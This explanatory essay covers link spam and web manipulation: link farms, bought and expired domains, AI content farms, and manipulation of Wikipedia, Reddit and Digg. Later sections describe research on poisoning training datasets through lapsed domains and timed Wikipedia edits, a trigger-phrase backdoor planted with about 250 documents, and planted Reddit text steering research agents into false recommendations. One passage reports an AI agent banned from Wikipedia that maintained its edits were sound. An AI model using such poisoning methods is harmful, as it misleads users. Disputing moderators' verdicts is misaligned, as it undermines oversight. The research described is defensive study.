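Someone who wants unearned links has an easier task than a scholar who wants unearned citations, because usually no editor or reviewer sees a link before it goes online. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, sort pages by how much control a spammer has over them. Spammers can do what they like with their own pages. They can add a link to some of other people's pages, such as a blog that accepts comments, but most pages are out of their reach. The paper also divides the PageRank of any group of pages into four parts:

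group's rank = static + in − out − sink

"Static" is the total of the fixed shares that the group's pages receive. "In" is the rank the group gains from outside links, "out" is the rank it loses through links to other sites, and "sink" is the rank lost at pages without outgoing links. A spammer can avoid both losses for free by linking only within the group. To gain more rank, the spammer has to add pages or get more outside links, for example by acquiring a site that already has them.

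| Attack | Examples | Change to the link graph | Does TrustRank stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create linking sites | Link farms, private networks | New sites and new links between them | Mostly |
| Obtain links from good sites | Paid links, comment spam, bait pages, rented sections | New links from trusted sites | No |
| Take over a linked site | Expired domains, purchased publications, abandoned subdomains | None at first | No |

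TrustRank gives a new site no trust of its own, however many pages the site has, so a link farm must first obtain trust from other sites. The farm can then multiply that trust. A target page that exchanges links with the farm's boosting pages ends up with about 3.1 times the incoming trust, compared with 0.85 times if it stands alone.

Paying for or planting a link on a good site breaks TrustRank's assumption that good sites seldom link to bad ones. Taking over a site that good sites already link to breaks the same assumption without anyone adding a link. The people who linked to the site honestly judged what was there at the time, but the TrustRank equation has no term for a site's owner or the age of a link.

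### What a link farm gains

In the earlier example, 1,000 boosting pages gave their target about 460 times the average page's rank. The whole farm holds only as much rank as 1,001 average pages, so the gain comes from concentrating that rank on one page. The target can't hold all of it because it has to send 85% of its own rank back to the boosting pages to avoid losing that share.

In *Link Spam Alliances*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina show how two farms can do better together. Each target links only to the other target, so neither sends rank back to its boosting pages. If the farms have *k* and *m* boosting pages, the first target's rank is

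*p*₀ = (α*k* + α²*m*) / ((1 + α)*N*) + 1/*N*

With 1,000 boosting pages in each farm and α = 0.85, each target's rank rises from 460/*N* to 851/*N* without any added pages. The two targets' share of the farms' combined rank increases from 46% to 85%. One person who owns both farms can use the same arrangement, which helps explain the appeal of private networks, groups of sites that share an owner but look independent.

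Farms that link so efficiently are also easy to spot. Wu and Davison (2005), in *Identifying Link Farm Spam Pages*, marked a page as suspect if at least three of the domains it linked to also linked back to it. They then added any page that linked to at least three suspect pages. In Yahoo's results for 140 searches, at least one suspect page appeared in the top 200 for about 68% of the searches, and in the top ten for about 9%. Spam mass is an estimate of how much of a site's rank comes from bad pages. In the AltaVista data, about 95% of the 25,000 sites it picked out were targets of very large farms.

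Neither method is conclusive. Friends who often link to one another's blogs form a similar pattern, and a sophisticated spammer can give up some rank by building an irregular link farm to avoid notice.

### What generated text changed

Early link farms could often be recognized by their text. *Web Spam Taxonomy* describes spammers who inserted search terms at random points in copied news articles, or joined sentences from different sources. A person could see at a glance that the result was nonsense. Large farms also tended to have far more pages than usual with exactly the same number of links, because one program had made them all.

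A language model can give each of a thousand sites in a link farm its own subject, style and invented author, which removes most of the clues in the text. But the sites still have to link to the farm's target to help it. Wu and Davison's test doesn't use text, so fluent filler doesn't affect it.

Cheap text makes the links easier to disguise. Suppose each of the 1,000 boosting pages also links to nine respectable sites, so that it looks like an ordinary article. The target's PageRank would then fall from 460/*N* to about 14/*N*, because nine-tenths of the rank the boosting pages pass on would go to those other sites. The spammer would need about 33,000 boosting pages to make up the difference. Paying people to write that many passable articles would be expensive, but a language model can produce them cheaply.

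NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, worked with the detection company Pangram to identify more than 3,000 "AI content farms". Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports more than 15,000 generated news sites in French alone. Neither count shows how many of the sites exist mainly to raise other sites' search rankings by linking to them, and there seems to be no published count of such sites. NewsGuard describes its farms as sites that earn advertising money or spread propaganda, which depends more on attracting readers than on linking to other sites.

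### Links from reputable sites

The simplest way to get a link from a good site is to pay for it. Search engines let site owners label links as paid or as posted by visitors, so that they needn't count in rankings, but link sellers have a strong incentive to leave the label off. Comment spam costs less than a paid link and is easier to spot. *Web Spam Taxonomy* gives the example of a blog comment that praises the story and then mentions a casino trip, with a link to the casino's site. A language model could write a comment that responds to the post, which would be harder for a moderator to spot.

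Some marketers rent space on a reputable site instead of paying for a link from it. They usually pay for articles in a special section or on a subdomain, according to *The SEO parasites buying, exploiting and ultimately killing online newsbrands* (Waugh, 2026). The marketer Vince Nero told Waugh that older sites with high authority rank more easily, so marketers look for ways to publish there. A ranking method that gives a whole host one score would apply that score to the rented section too, even if nobody had linked to its articles.

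Buying a whole site helps a target page much more than buying one link on it. In the earlier example, one of the 50 links on a very prominent page was worth about 1,300 boosting pages. A new owner of that page can delete the other 49 links, which makes the remaining link to the target worth about 67,000 boosting pages for as long as the page's old incoming links last.

### Publications that came back

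The Unofficial Apple Weblog, known as TUAW, ran from 2004 until AOL closed it in 2015. Yahoo sold the domain, without the archive, to Web Orange Limited in 2024, according to an Engadget report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Apple Blog TUAW Returns as A.I. Slop*. According to 404 Media's *A beloved tech blog TUAW is now publishing AI articles*, the new owners ran the old articles through a summarisation tool and published the results. They also put former writers' names and generated author photographs on new articles that appeared to be generated. Christina Warren, who had left about 15 years earlier, found her name on more than 1,500 articles.

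Readers can easily notice when a site has been refilled in this way. Boing Boing's *The Unofficial Apple Weblog returns as plagiarized hyperslop* (2024) points out that a buyer can use a dead site more subtly, by linking from it to other sites to pass on its search standing. The buyer then needs only enough text to make the site look active.

Like TUAW, the much-loved independent blog The Hairpin closed and then reappeared full of generated articles. WIRED's Kate Knibbs started with that blog and traced over 2,000 such sites to one entrepreneur in Serbia, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*. They included the former sites of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily and of the Trump Plaza, and an official Vatican website.

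A domain's links can be worth inheriting even if its previous owner had a bad reputation. Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, shut down in 2018. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Someone Has Brought Cambridge Analytica Back as a Zombie Slop Farm*, found its old domain publishing AI-written articles about privacy and pop psychology, with extensive plagiarism and at least one invented author. Many of the links to that domain probably come from coverage of the scandal, but PageRank counts critical links the same as approving ones.

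*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that Brown Brothers Media buys established online publications that are still operating and fills them with many thousands of AI-generated articles a month. In 2025 the company said its network had passed 50 million page views a month, a figure outsiders can't easily check. Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that articles from the company's sites VegOut, Silicon Canals and Space Daily often appeared at the top of Google News' "For You" tab.

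Waugh describes a similar business, Clickout Media, which bought sports, video game and technology sites, then added AI-written articles and links to offshore casinos. Former employees believe the company did this to hundreds of sites. For a time it kept some human journalists on their usual subjects, and they believed this was meant to preserve the sites' reputations. Sites like these can earn up to 35% of what gamblers lose at the casinos they link to. Waugh cites a suggestion that Clickout paid at least £12 million for one publication, Gambling Insider.

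Such prices are indirect evidence that an established reputation is still scarce, even though articles now cost almost nothing to produce. The buyers also get readers, a name and existing income, so links account for only part of the price.

Spammers have even taken over parts of sites that a careful person might choose as seeds. 404 Media found one spam operation on web addresses belonging to Nvidia, Stanford, the American Council on Education, NPR and vaccines.gov. The NPR address seems to have been left over from a project that NPR started in 2014. Nvidia's went offline less than two hours after the reporter asked about it. How much such spam gains from a link-based score depends on how the graph groups pages. If each host has its own score, the spammer inherits only the links to the abandoned address, but if the graph merges everything under stanford.edu, the spam gets the score of the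 whole domain.

### Google's rules and their effect

In March 2024 Google announced three spam policies that cover much of this. The expired domain abuse policy forbids buying a lapsed domain mainly to use its old ranking to promote low-value content. The scaled content abuse policy forbids publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or programs wrote them. The site reputation abuse policy forbids placing a third party's content on an established site to exploit the site's ranking. All three depend on purpose, so Google has to judge why a page exists, and a language model can make a page look as if it exists for readers.

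These rules are hard to apply to a company that buys a working publication, because the domain has not expired and the new owner is no longer a third party. That leaves mainly the rule on scaled content, which Google's spokesperson cited when Waugh asked about Clickout.

Penalties can be severe. Google penalised Techopedia, a technology site that Clickout had taken over, for reputation abuse in 2024, and Waugh could not find it in March 2026 even by searching for its name. Esports Insider and Videogamer, two other Clickout sites, also seemed to have vanished from Google that month, and many of their staff lost their jobs. But the penalties came after the buyers had time to profit, and the public loses a real publication whether or not Google penalises the site. Owners typically abandon a penalised site, and Clickout had been buying new ones.

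Google ran another spam update in August 2026, and its vice-president Rajan Patel said that its spam team was still well resourced (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Confirms Its Search Spam Team Is Fighting Spam*). The update does not seem to have stopped Brown Brothers Media. Harrison Dupré and Christian write that Google took no lasting action when they first asked about the company, and appeared to do so only after they published their investigation on 17 September. By the end of the month, Brown Brothers Media had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

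Nero also told Waugh that Google tends to act quickly once the press exposes a site. But cases found by journalists are a biased sample, because nobody writes about a spam site that Google removed before it attracted readers. The cases show that large operations can get past the rules for months or years, but not what share of attempts the rules stop.

Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Email Notifications For Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions No Longer Impact* that Google's manual penalties for site reputation abuse have had no effect on results in the European Economic Area since 30 August 2026. This may allow a better test, because anyone could search for the same terms inside and outside the area and see how much higher penalised sites rank where the penalty doesn't apply. No such comparison seems to have been published yet.

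### Lapsed domains and timed edits in training data

Expired domains can also affect training datasets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets that consist of web addresses with labels or captions. The publishers don't supply the images, so each user downloads them from those addresses, sometimes years later, and gets whatever the current owner of each address serves.

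Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets. The share was generally higher for older datasets, because more of their domains had lapsed. Earlier research had found that changing 0.01% of a dataset could be enough to plant a chosen error in a model, but the attacker in that research could also change the captions, which someone who buys a lapsed domain cannot do. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind.

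The paper's other attack targeted text datasets built from Wikipedia. The encyclopedia's editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but a dataset built from a stored copy keeps whatever was on the page when the copy was made. The copies were made on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time a false edit to be included even if an editor removed it soon afterwards.

Six of the ten image datasets have since added the researchers' recommended fix, a digital fingerprint for each file that lets a downloader reject any file that has changed. This check also rejects images that someone has merely resized. For encyclopedias, the researchers recommended copying pages in random order or waiting long enough to include moderators' corrections. They told Wikipedia about the weakness.

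A fingerprint protects a dataset only against changes made after its publishers collected the material. Common Crawl stores the pages, so someone who later buys a site can't alter an old crawl. But each new crawl collects what the current owner publishes, and the crawler would collect the revived TUAW as readily as it collected the original.

Later work suggests that the number of documents an attacker plants matters more than their share of the dataset. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could make language models produce gibberish whenever they met a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text. Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the study did not establish that so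 few documents could produce subtler or more dangerous behaviour. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, so they did not test whether a crawler would collect them and a quality filter would keep them.

### Optimising for Common Crawl

Marketers now also want links to get more of a client's pages into training data. Common Crawl publishes the harmonic centrality scores that help it decide how many pages to take from each site. According to Burns, who works for Common Crawl, search marketers compare a client's centrality with competitors', track it over time, and judge possible sources of links by their position in the graph. A free tool built by the consultant Metehan Yesilyurt covers about 18 million domains. Burns expects the measure to become a standard feature of marketing software.

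Berry argues in *Common Crawl harmonic centrality is the new metric for AI optimization* that better centrality leads to more crawling, then to more training text, and then to models treating the brand as trustworthy and recommending it. Libert (2026) advises companies in *AI Visibility Starts at Crawl Time* to seek placements on publishers "deeply embedded in the web's core". Both work for firms that sell help with being visible in AI answers, so their articles show what marketers are trying to do but are poor evidence that it works.

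Nobody has shown that gaining links makes AI models mention a brand more often. Common Crawl's engineers have confirmed only that links can lead its crawler to fetch more of a site's pages. Many sites would gain little from this because the crawler already fetches almost all of their known pages. Any extra pages would then have to pass filters that usually ignore links. No study has measured whether a model mentions a brand more often because a crawl contained more of the brand's own pages.

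So far, marketers have found only a correlation between centrality and AI citations. Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia rank near the top by centrality, and AI systems cite them often. But these sites are also popular, enormous and easy to find in a live search. Preliminary figures that Burns quotes from the marketer Brie Moreau point to live search as the explanation. Pages ranked first on Google had a 46% to 48% chance of being cited by AI, compared with about 20% for those ranked tenth. Yesilyurt, in *Common Crawl, LLM Training Data, and the Domain Authority Question*, does not claim that centrality is the main cause of citations and asks for more rigorous research.

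Buying links to influence AI models could damage the link graph even if it has no effect on the models. Companies that believe it works will pay for links from central sites, and Common Crawl's centrality formula gives a bought link the same weight as one someone made out of admiration. Buyers of old publications may gain more than most, because they need room in the crawl for thousands of new articles. They would get that room through the centrality that comes from links people gave to the previous owners.

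## Manipulating editors and voters

Buying a respected publication can cost millions of pounds, but adding a reference to Wikipedia or a comment to Reddit is free. These additions also reach people who never visit either site, because developers train models on both sites and chatbots cite them.

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The 25 most cited sites received 23.8% of all citations. Wikipedia received 15.2% of those, or about 3.6% of the total, the largest share of any of the 7,675 sites cited. Reddit is more prominent when people ask what to buy. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, mention an industry analysis of more than 4 billion citations in which Reddit was the most cited site across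 ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews.

A single page can matter more than these shares suggest, because AI systems return to the same few pages for questions on the same subject. Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, cited one YouTube video 19 times when Zhang and colleagues asked it differently worded questions about cancelling an American internet service. Anyone who can edit or comment on such a page could influence many answers.

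### Adding and checking

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) sorts web pages by who can publish on them. Publishing on an editorial page, such as a newspaper's, requires an institution's authority. Only sellers can publish on commercial pages, and they have to fill in a fixed product form. Anyone with an account can post free text on user-generated pages without an editor's approval. Wikipedia, Reddit and the link-sharing site Digg, which relaunched in 2026, all let people publish before their contributions are checked.

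| Site | Who may add | Who checks | How removal works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Other volunteers | Any editor can undo an edit, but only administrators can delete a page |
| Reddit | Any account holder | Voters, volunteer moderators, Reddit's own software | Moderators or the company remove posts and ban accounts |
| Digg (2026 beta) | Any account holder | Voters, the company's staff and software | The company bans accounts |

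Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires agreement in a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. Wikipedia's criteria for speedy deletion let an administrator skip the discussion in clear-cut cases, and anyone can request this.

Checking an article usually takes much longer than generating one. If a generated article has 30 sentences with citations and an editor needs four minutes to find and read each source, checking the article takes two hours, while a language model can write it in about a minute. A Reddit moderator can read a comment recommending a product in seconds, but may have to look through the account's other posts to judge whether the writer used the product.

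### Generated articles on Wikipedia

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff made an early count of generated articles in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024). They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024. They set each detector to flag about 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people wrote with language models. GPTZero flagged 5.36% of the new articles, so they estimated that at least 4.36% were generated.

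The flagged articles had 0.67 footnotes per sentence, compared with 0.97 for all new articles, and about a fifth as many outgoing links per word. Both detectors flagged 45 of the new articles but none of the old ones, so those 45 were very probably generated. Brooks and colleagues read the edit histories of all 45 and found that eight promoted businesses, websites or other organisations. One of these eight described a British estate and its notable residents. The house was for sale, nearly all the article's reference links were dead, and one was labelled "fictional".

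Another eight pushed a point of view, often on politics. One editor changed the listed outcome of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and within an hour created a new, apparently generated article about an uprising in the same place. Other editors later removed the flagged pages and banned the first for using several accounts. Most of the 45 already carried a warning from a moderator or a bot, so Wikipedia's volunteers had noticed many of the problems without a detector.

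Wiki Education, which teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, brings in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, according to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles by Wiki Education participants, or 5.8%. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning that they cited real, relevant-sounding sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Wiki Education's staff spent far more time cleaning up the articles than participants had probably spent making them.

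In Wiki Education's student programme, the share of added text that Pangram flagged as AI-generated peaked in spring 2025. It had fallen to just above 10% by 2026, according to the organisation's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026). Wiki Education had begun emailing participants whose text was flagged and asking them to quote the passage behind each claim. The 10% includes drafts and exercises that never became articles, so it is not the share of students' published work that is generated. The students are also supervised beginners, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 count on all new articles.

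Wikipedia's editors tightened their rules in several steps:

- In August 2025 they allowed administrators to delete unreviewed generated articles without discussion. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists the signs that qualify, which are leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" and citations to invented or unrelated works.
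- On 24 November 2025 they adopted a guideline against generating new articles from scratch, which Willison (2025) quotes.
- On 20 March 2026 they extended the ban to text in existing articles. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Quartz. Editors may still use a language model to copyedit their own writing, or to help translate from a language they know well enough to check the result.

Most of these signs are quick to check, so administrators can act on them without discussion. But they don't include the most common fault Wiki Education found, which was citing a real, relevant source that doesn't contain the claim. Even a careful review can miss such faults. In an April 2026 deletion discussion on Wikipedia's artificial intelligence resources page, an editor examined a suspected AI-generated article that had been through a quality review. The article said a journalist had spent "almost eleven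 months" in jail, but its sources said more than eleven.

Another guideline, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content*, shifts some of the work back to the person who added the text. If an editor has a history of AI use, others may revert that editor's changes to existing pages without reviewing them. This saves a great deal of work but removes some good edits. It also requires identifying the right people, and under the March guideline, writing style alone is not enough evidence because some people naturally write like a chatbot.

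Some contributors broke the rules in good faith or for modest pay. Wikipedia editors restricted some people paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations had swapped sources or added unsourced sentences (404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*). They also banned an autonomous AI agent that had added articles on subjects such as Constitutional AI, a method of training models. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent maintained that its edits had cited verifiable sources.

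### The Pravda network's reference links

A propagandist can influence Wikipedia by getting a site into its references. The Pravda network consists of roughly 90 websites that republish content from pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and Russian state media, largely by machine translation. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, a company in Crimea. The EU sanctioned Tigerweb in 2025, but the network was still active in March 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

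DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Russian-language pages had 922 of the links, Ukrainian pages 580 and English pages 133. Most pointed to crimea-news.com, which belongs to the oldest part of the network. Some of the pages were about local politics, biographies or the course of the war.

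The count does not show who added the links or why. The network's operators may have added some, but Ukrainian pages with such links often documented Russian military losses, which a pro-Kremlin editor would be unlikely to promote. The editors of those pages may have needed a source for a local event. A program cannot distinguish their links from ones the operators added. A team that used Wikipedia's references as its examples of good writing, as Meta did for LLaMA, could have included Pravda articles among them.

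Professional writers have also linked to the network. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found 919 sites outside the network that linked to its articles between July 2024 and July 2025. For *Link by link* (2025), its analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English:

| How the page treated the Pravda article | Share of pages |
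|---|---|
| As a credible source | 81% |
| As Russian, without mentioning an information operation | 11% |
| As part of a Russia-aligned operation | 3% |
| Link only in a side area, such as comments | 5% |

Over three-quarters of the 303 sites mainly published commentary, but nearly a fifth were news outlets, fact-checkers, universities or non-profits. Articles in The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes were among those that treated the network as credible. About 40% of the linking pages mentioned Russia or Ukraine in their headlines, which suggests that writers came across Pravda articles while searching for material on the war. The network publishes an article every few seconds, so it covers almost any development in the war.

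This is the clearest evidence that editors at trusted sites link to unreliable sources without noticing. But Pravda is a propaganda network whose articles are mostly copied and translated, so the evidence does not show how often the same editors link to pages that a language model wrote. It also does not show that the links changed AI systems' answers. ISD notes that some studies found leading models repeating the network's narratives up to 33% of the time, while its own recent study found that popular models rarely cite the network.

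### Reddit posts written for chatbots

Most known manipulation on Reddit is commercial. The Verge's *Can Reddit fend off a new wave of AI SEO spam?* describes a case in which someone asked a skincare forum about a particular acne spray. An account called Primary-Taro4254 replied that it had not tried that brand, then recommended a similar spray from Honeydew Labs. A reader might not notice anything wrong with one such reply, and a chatbot that fetches several threads may find the same brand recommended in each. Schuster and colleagues showed that repetition can influence a model more than the source of a claim does.

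Firms sell this kind of manipulation as a service. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* describes companies using bots, fake accounts and paid human posters to promote brands. One company, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents" that publish blog articles and Reddit posts, which it says will help customers rank in search and appear in AI answers.

The moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about improving one's body and health, found that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were posting there to influence chatbots. In June 2026 they banned new standalone posts on both subjects and limited discussion of them to weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). One weekly thread is easier to monitor than dozens of separate posts, but people with honest questions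 about peptides can no longer start their own discussions.

Reddit says its AI catches 25,000 spammy posts a day, according to The Next Web's *Reddit fights AI marketing ‘slop’ with its own AI*. That figure doesn't show how many it misses, and Tech Brew reports that there is no reliable estimate of how much of Reddit is AI-generated. In 2024, Brooks and colleagues ran 3,000 long comments from political forums through GPTZero, which gave under 1% of them a score above 0.5. But detectors have trouble judging comments, and skincare companies don't advertise in political forums.

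### Thirteen words in a search result

The press has reported that planted text puts false recommendations in 38% to 62% of AI answers. That figure comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech, who tested three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. These agents break a question into many web searches, collect the results and write a report with citations. All three used Google results and the model GPT-4o-mini. The study used 176 questions in 11 groups, each on one subject, such as antivirus software, brunch or dating apps.

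The researchers first ran the questions without interference and recorded which pages the agents retrieved. Between 17% and 23% of the pages were on sites where users write the content, and Reddit supplied more than half of those. For each page *u*, the researchers calculated how often it came up within a group:

recurrence(*u*) = questions for which the agent retrieved *u* / questions in the group

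They then targeted the one or three user-written pages that came up most often in each group. When an agent retrieved a targeted page, their program added about 13 words to the search engine's short excerpt before passing it to the agent, and they posted nothing online. The added words recommended something that did not exist, such as a Mexican restaurant in Austin called Sol Azteca.

The agents never mentioned the invented name unless they had received the altered excerpt, so

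*P*(mention) = *P*(excerpt received) × *P*(mention, given that it was received)

The 38% to 62% range is the last term, which leaves out every run in which the agent never received the altered text. The rates across all runs are lower:

| Agent | Pages altered | Runs that received altered text | Mentions in those runs | Mentions in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 1 | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
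| Co-STORM | 3 | 66.1% | 61.9% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 1 | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| STORM | 3 | 87.5% | 52.4% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 1 | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| OmniThink | 3 | 78.7% | 41.7% | 32.8% |

It is still alarming that so little text put a false recommendation in 22% to 46% of reports. The results varied widely by subject. When the agents received the altered text, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, and an invented cryptocurrency investment in 0% to 30%. The agents almost never received altered text on supplements for weight loss or muscle, because few user-written pages recurred for those subjects.

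The main test favours the attacker because it puts the planted sentence in the search excerpt, which has about 25 words. A real attacker cannot make Google choose that sentence. Zhang and colleagues also tested whole Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of a typical 1,000-word thread. The invented name then appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. In another test, with 460 questions about poorly studied supplements, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound 10% of the time.

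The researchers did not test whether moderators would remove the text before a search engine indexed it, or how long the page would stay near the top of the results. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model. The researchers could not safely test commercial agents, because that would have required posting false claims online, but they counted the sources those agents cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, so the danger probably varies widely between products.

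### Votes on the relaunched Digg

Digg, founded in 2004, was one of the first popular sites where users voted on links. Its founder Kevin Rose bought it back with Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian in 2025. The new version's open beta began on 14 January 2026 (TechSpot, 2026). Rose had hoped that AI would take over moderators' routine chores, according to The Verge (2026). Two months after the launch, Digg closed the site and laid off much of its staff.

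Digg's old links helped attract the spammers. Chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote in a statement that the company immediately saw search spammers posting that Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority", as quoted in Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026). The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own and outside detection tools, according to The Verge. Mezzell concluded that a site whose votes and comments can't be trusted has "lost the foundation a community platform is built on", as quoted in Swipe File's *Digg.com re-launched, then closed down bc of AI spam* (2026).

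Votes are especially easy to fake in bulk because one account can vote on every post. Suppose a link needs 100 votes to reach the front page, and someone creates 20,000 accounts. If the site bans 99% of them, the remaining 200 can still put any number of links there. On a larger site, where popular posts get thousands of votes, those 200 accounts would matter less, but they could still lift a new post above others in a quiet forum.

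Digg's failure is weaker evidence about voting than Mezzell's statement suggests. The company published no figures on how many votes were fake or how much they changed the rankings. It also said, in a post on X quoted by Daily Dot, that it had not found "the right product-market fit", and a new competitor to Reddit could fail without any bots. Reddit faces the same kind of spam and still operates, with the advantage of long account histories and established moderators.

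Perez reports in *Digg relaunches as an AI news aggregator after previous reboot failed* that Digg later returned as an AI news aggregator that tracks influential people. This replaces open voting with a system closer to TrustRank's seed set, where only selected people's choices count. It is much harder for bots to influence but gives ordinary users less say.

### Curators who find sources through AI

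Well-meaning editors can also weaken the signal. Wiki Education advises its participants not to draft text with a chatbot but says that AI tools can help them find sources. This advice is sensible because a person still reads the source and decides whether to cite it, but that person is choosing from what the tool offers, some of which is AI-generated.

Allaham and Diakopoulos ran Pangram on 19,154 pages cited by the four AI search tools and classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true shares may be higher, because Pangram missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as generated. The 25 most cited sites supplied only 2.9% of the generated pages, so people who use these tools to look beyond the obvious sources are the most likely to be given a generated page.

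Linking only to established publications reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles published by American newspapers in summer 2025, which found signs of AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. An editor who links to a local paper's article may have no way to tell whether AI was used to write it.

A link to a generated page still records a real judgment if the editor has read the page. It is worth much less if the editor trusted a chatbot's summary without opening the page, but the two links look the same.

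No one seems to have published a measurement of how often trusted sites now link to generated pages, though this rate matters for every method that spreads trust along links. Visokay and colleagues measured how much generated text prominent domains contain, but not how much they link to. ISD counted the sites that linked to one network, but not how many other links those sites made. Allaham and Diakopoulos measured what AI tools cite, but not what people then did with the results.

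As an invented example, suppose trusted sites find 30% of their links through AI search, 16% of those links lead to generated pages, and half of those pages are bad. Then 2.4% of all the trusted sites' links go to bad pages. In the earlier worst-case model of TrustRank, where bad sites link only to one another, the bad sites would receive about 12% of all trust, compared with none if trusted sites used no AI-assisted links and made no other mistakes.

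Measuring the real share would be fairly simple. A researcher could take a few hundred hand-checked sites, collect the outgoing links that first appeared in each year since 2021, and run a detector on the linked pages. People would have to check a sample of the flagged pages for quality, because applying TrustRank requires knowing how many are bad, not only how many are generated. The Common Crawl archive already contains much of the data.

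### Histories, blocklists and delay

Wikipedia's best defence is its public record of who changed what and when. For *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022), ISD mapped the other edits of accounts that had edited the English article on the Russo-Ukrainian war and were later blocked. The map suggested that some people had split their edits on related pages among several accounts to avoid detection. ISD then picked out the edits that added references to state-backed media, which gave moderators a much shorter list to examine. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* describes a similar use of revision histories to find when editors added and removed such references.

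A program that uses Wikipedia's references as a quality signal could also use the edit history, giving more weight to a reference that has stayed in place for years on a busy page than to one that a new account added yesterday. An ordinary link graph omits this information because it records only that the link exists.

Account age is a weaker safeguard because spammers can wait for their accounts to age or buy old ones. By 2024, companies were already buying established Reddit accounts to promote products, according to 404 Media. Requiring an old account still makes each fake vote more expensive, which matters most to someone who needs thousands of them.

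A blocklist of sources works well against a known network such as Pravda, at least until its operators register new domains, but it works badly on Reddit because planted and honest comments appear on the same domain. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight user-written sites in Co-STORM, which completely stops this attack on those sites. A language model's average rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, but the researchers warn that such ratings mostly reflect how well the agent writes and may not reflect the loss of first-hand advice.

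Filters that examine the text did not help much. One common method removes text that a language model rates as unpredictable, because some attacks use garbled strings of words. The planted recommendations were slightly more predictable than ordinary Reddit comments, so this filter would have removed the ordinary ones first. Comparing the finished report with a clean one also failed, because a single added recommendation changes the report very little. Screening every user-written excerpt with a language model would require 7% to 11% more model calls, but the researchers don't report how many planted sentences it would catch.

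Waiting before using new posts is easy, and it gives human moderators time to remove spam. If they remove half of the remaining spam each day, only an eighth of it will be left after three days. The earlier advice to wait before copying an encyclopedia into a training dataset rests on the same reasoning. A chatbot that waits three days can't use this morning's posts, which is a serious drawback for news but hardly matters for advice on pruning roses.

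Waiting helps only if somebody checks the material in the meantime. One editor on Chinese Wikipedia wrote hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade, until 2022.

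## Webrings, blogrolls, directories and vouching

A person looks at each site before linking to it from a webring, blogroll or edited directory, whereas Wikipedia and Reddit publish strangers' contributions first and check them later. Webrings, blogrolls and edited directories date from the 1990s, and a few small search engines now use lists of this kind to find pages that people wrote.

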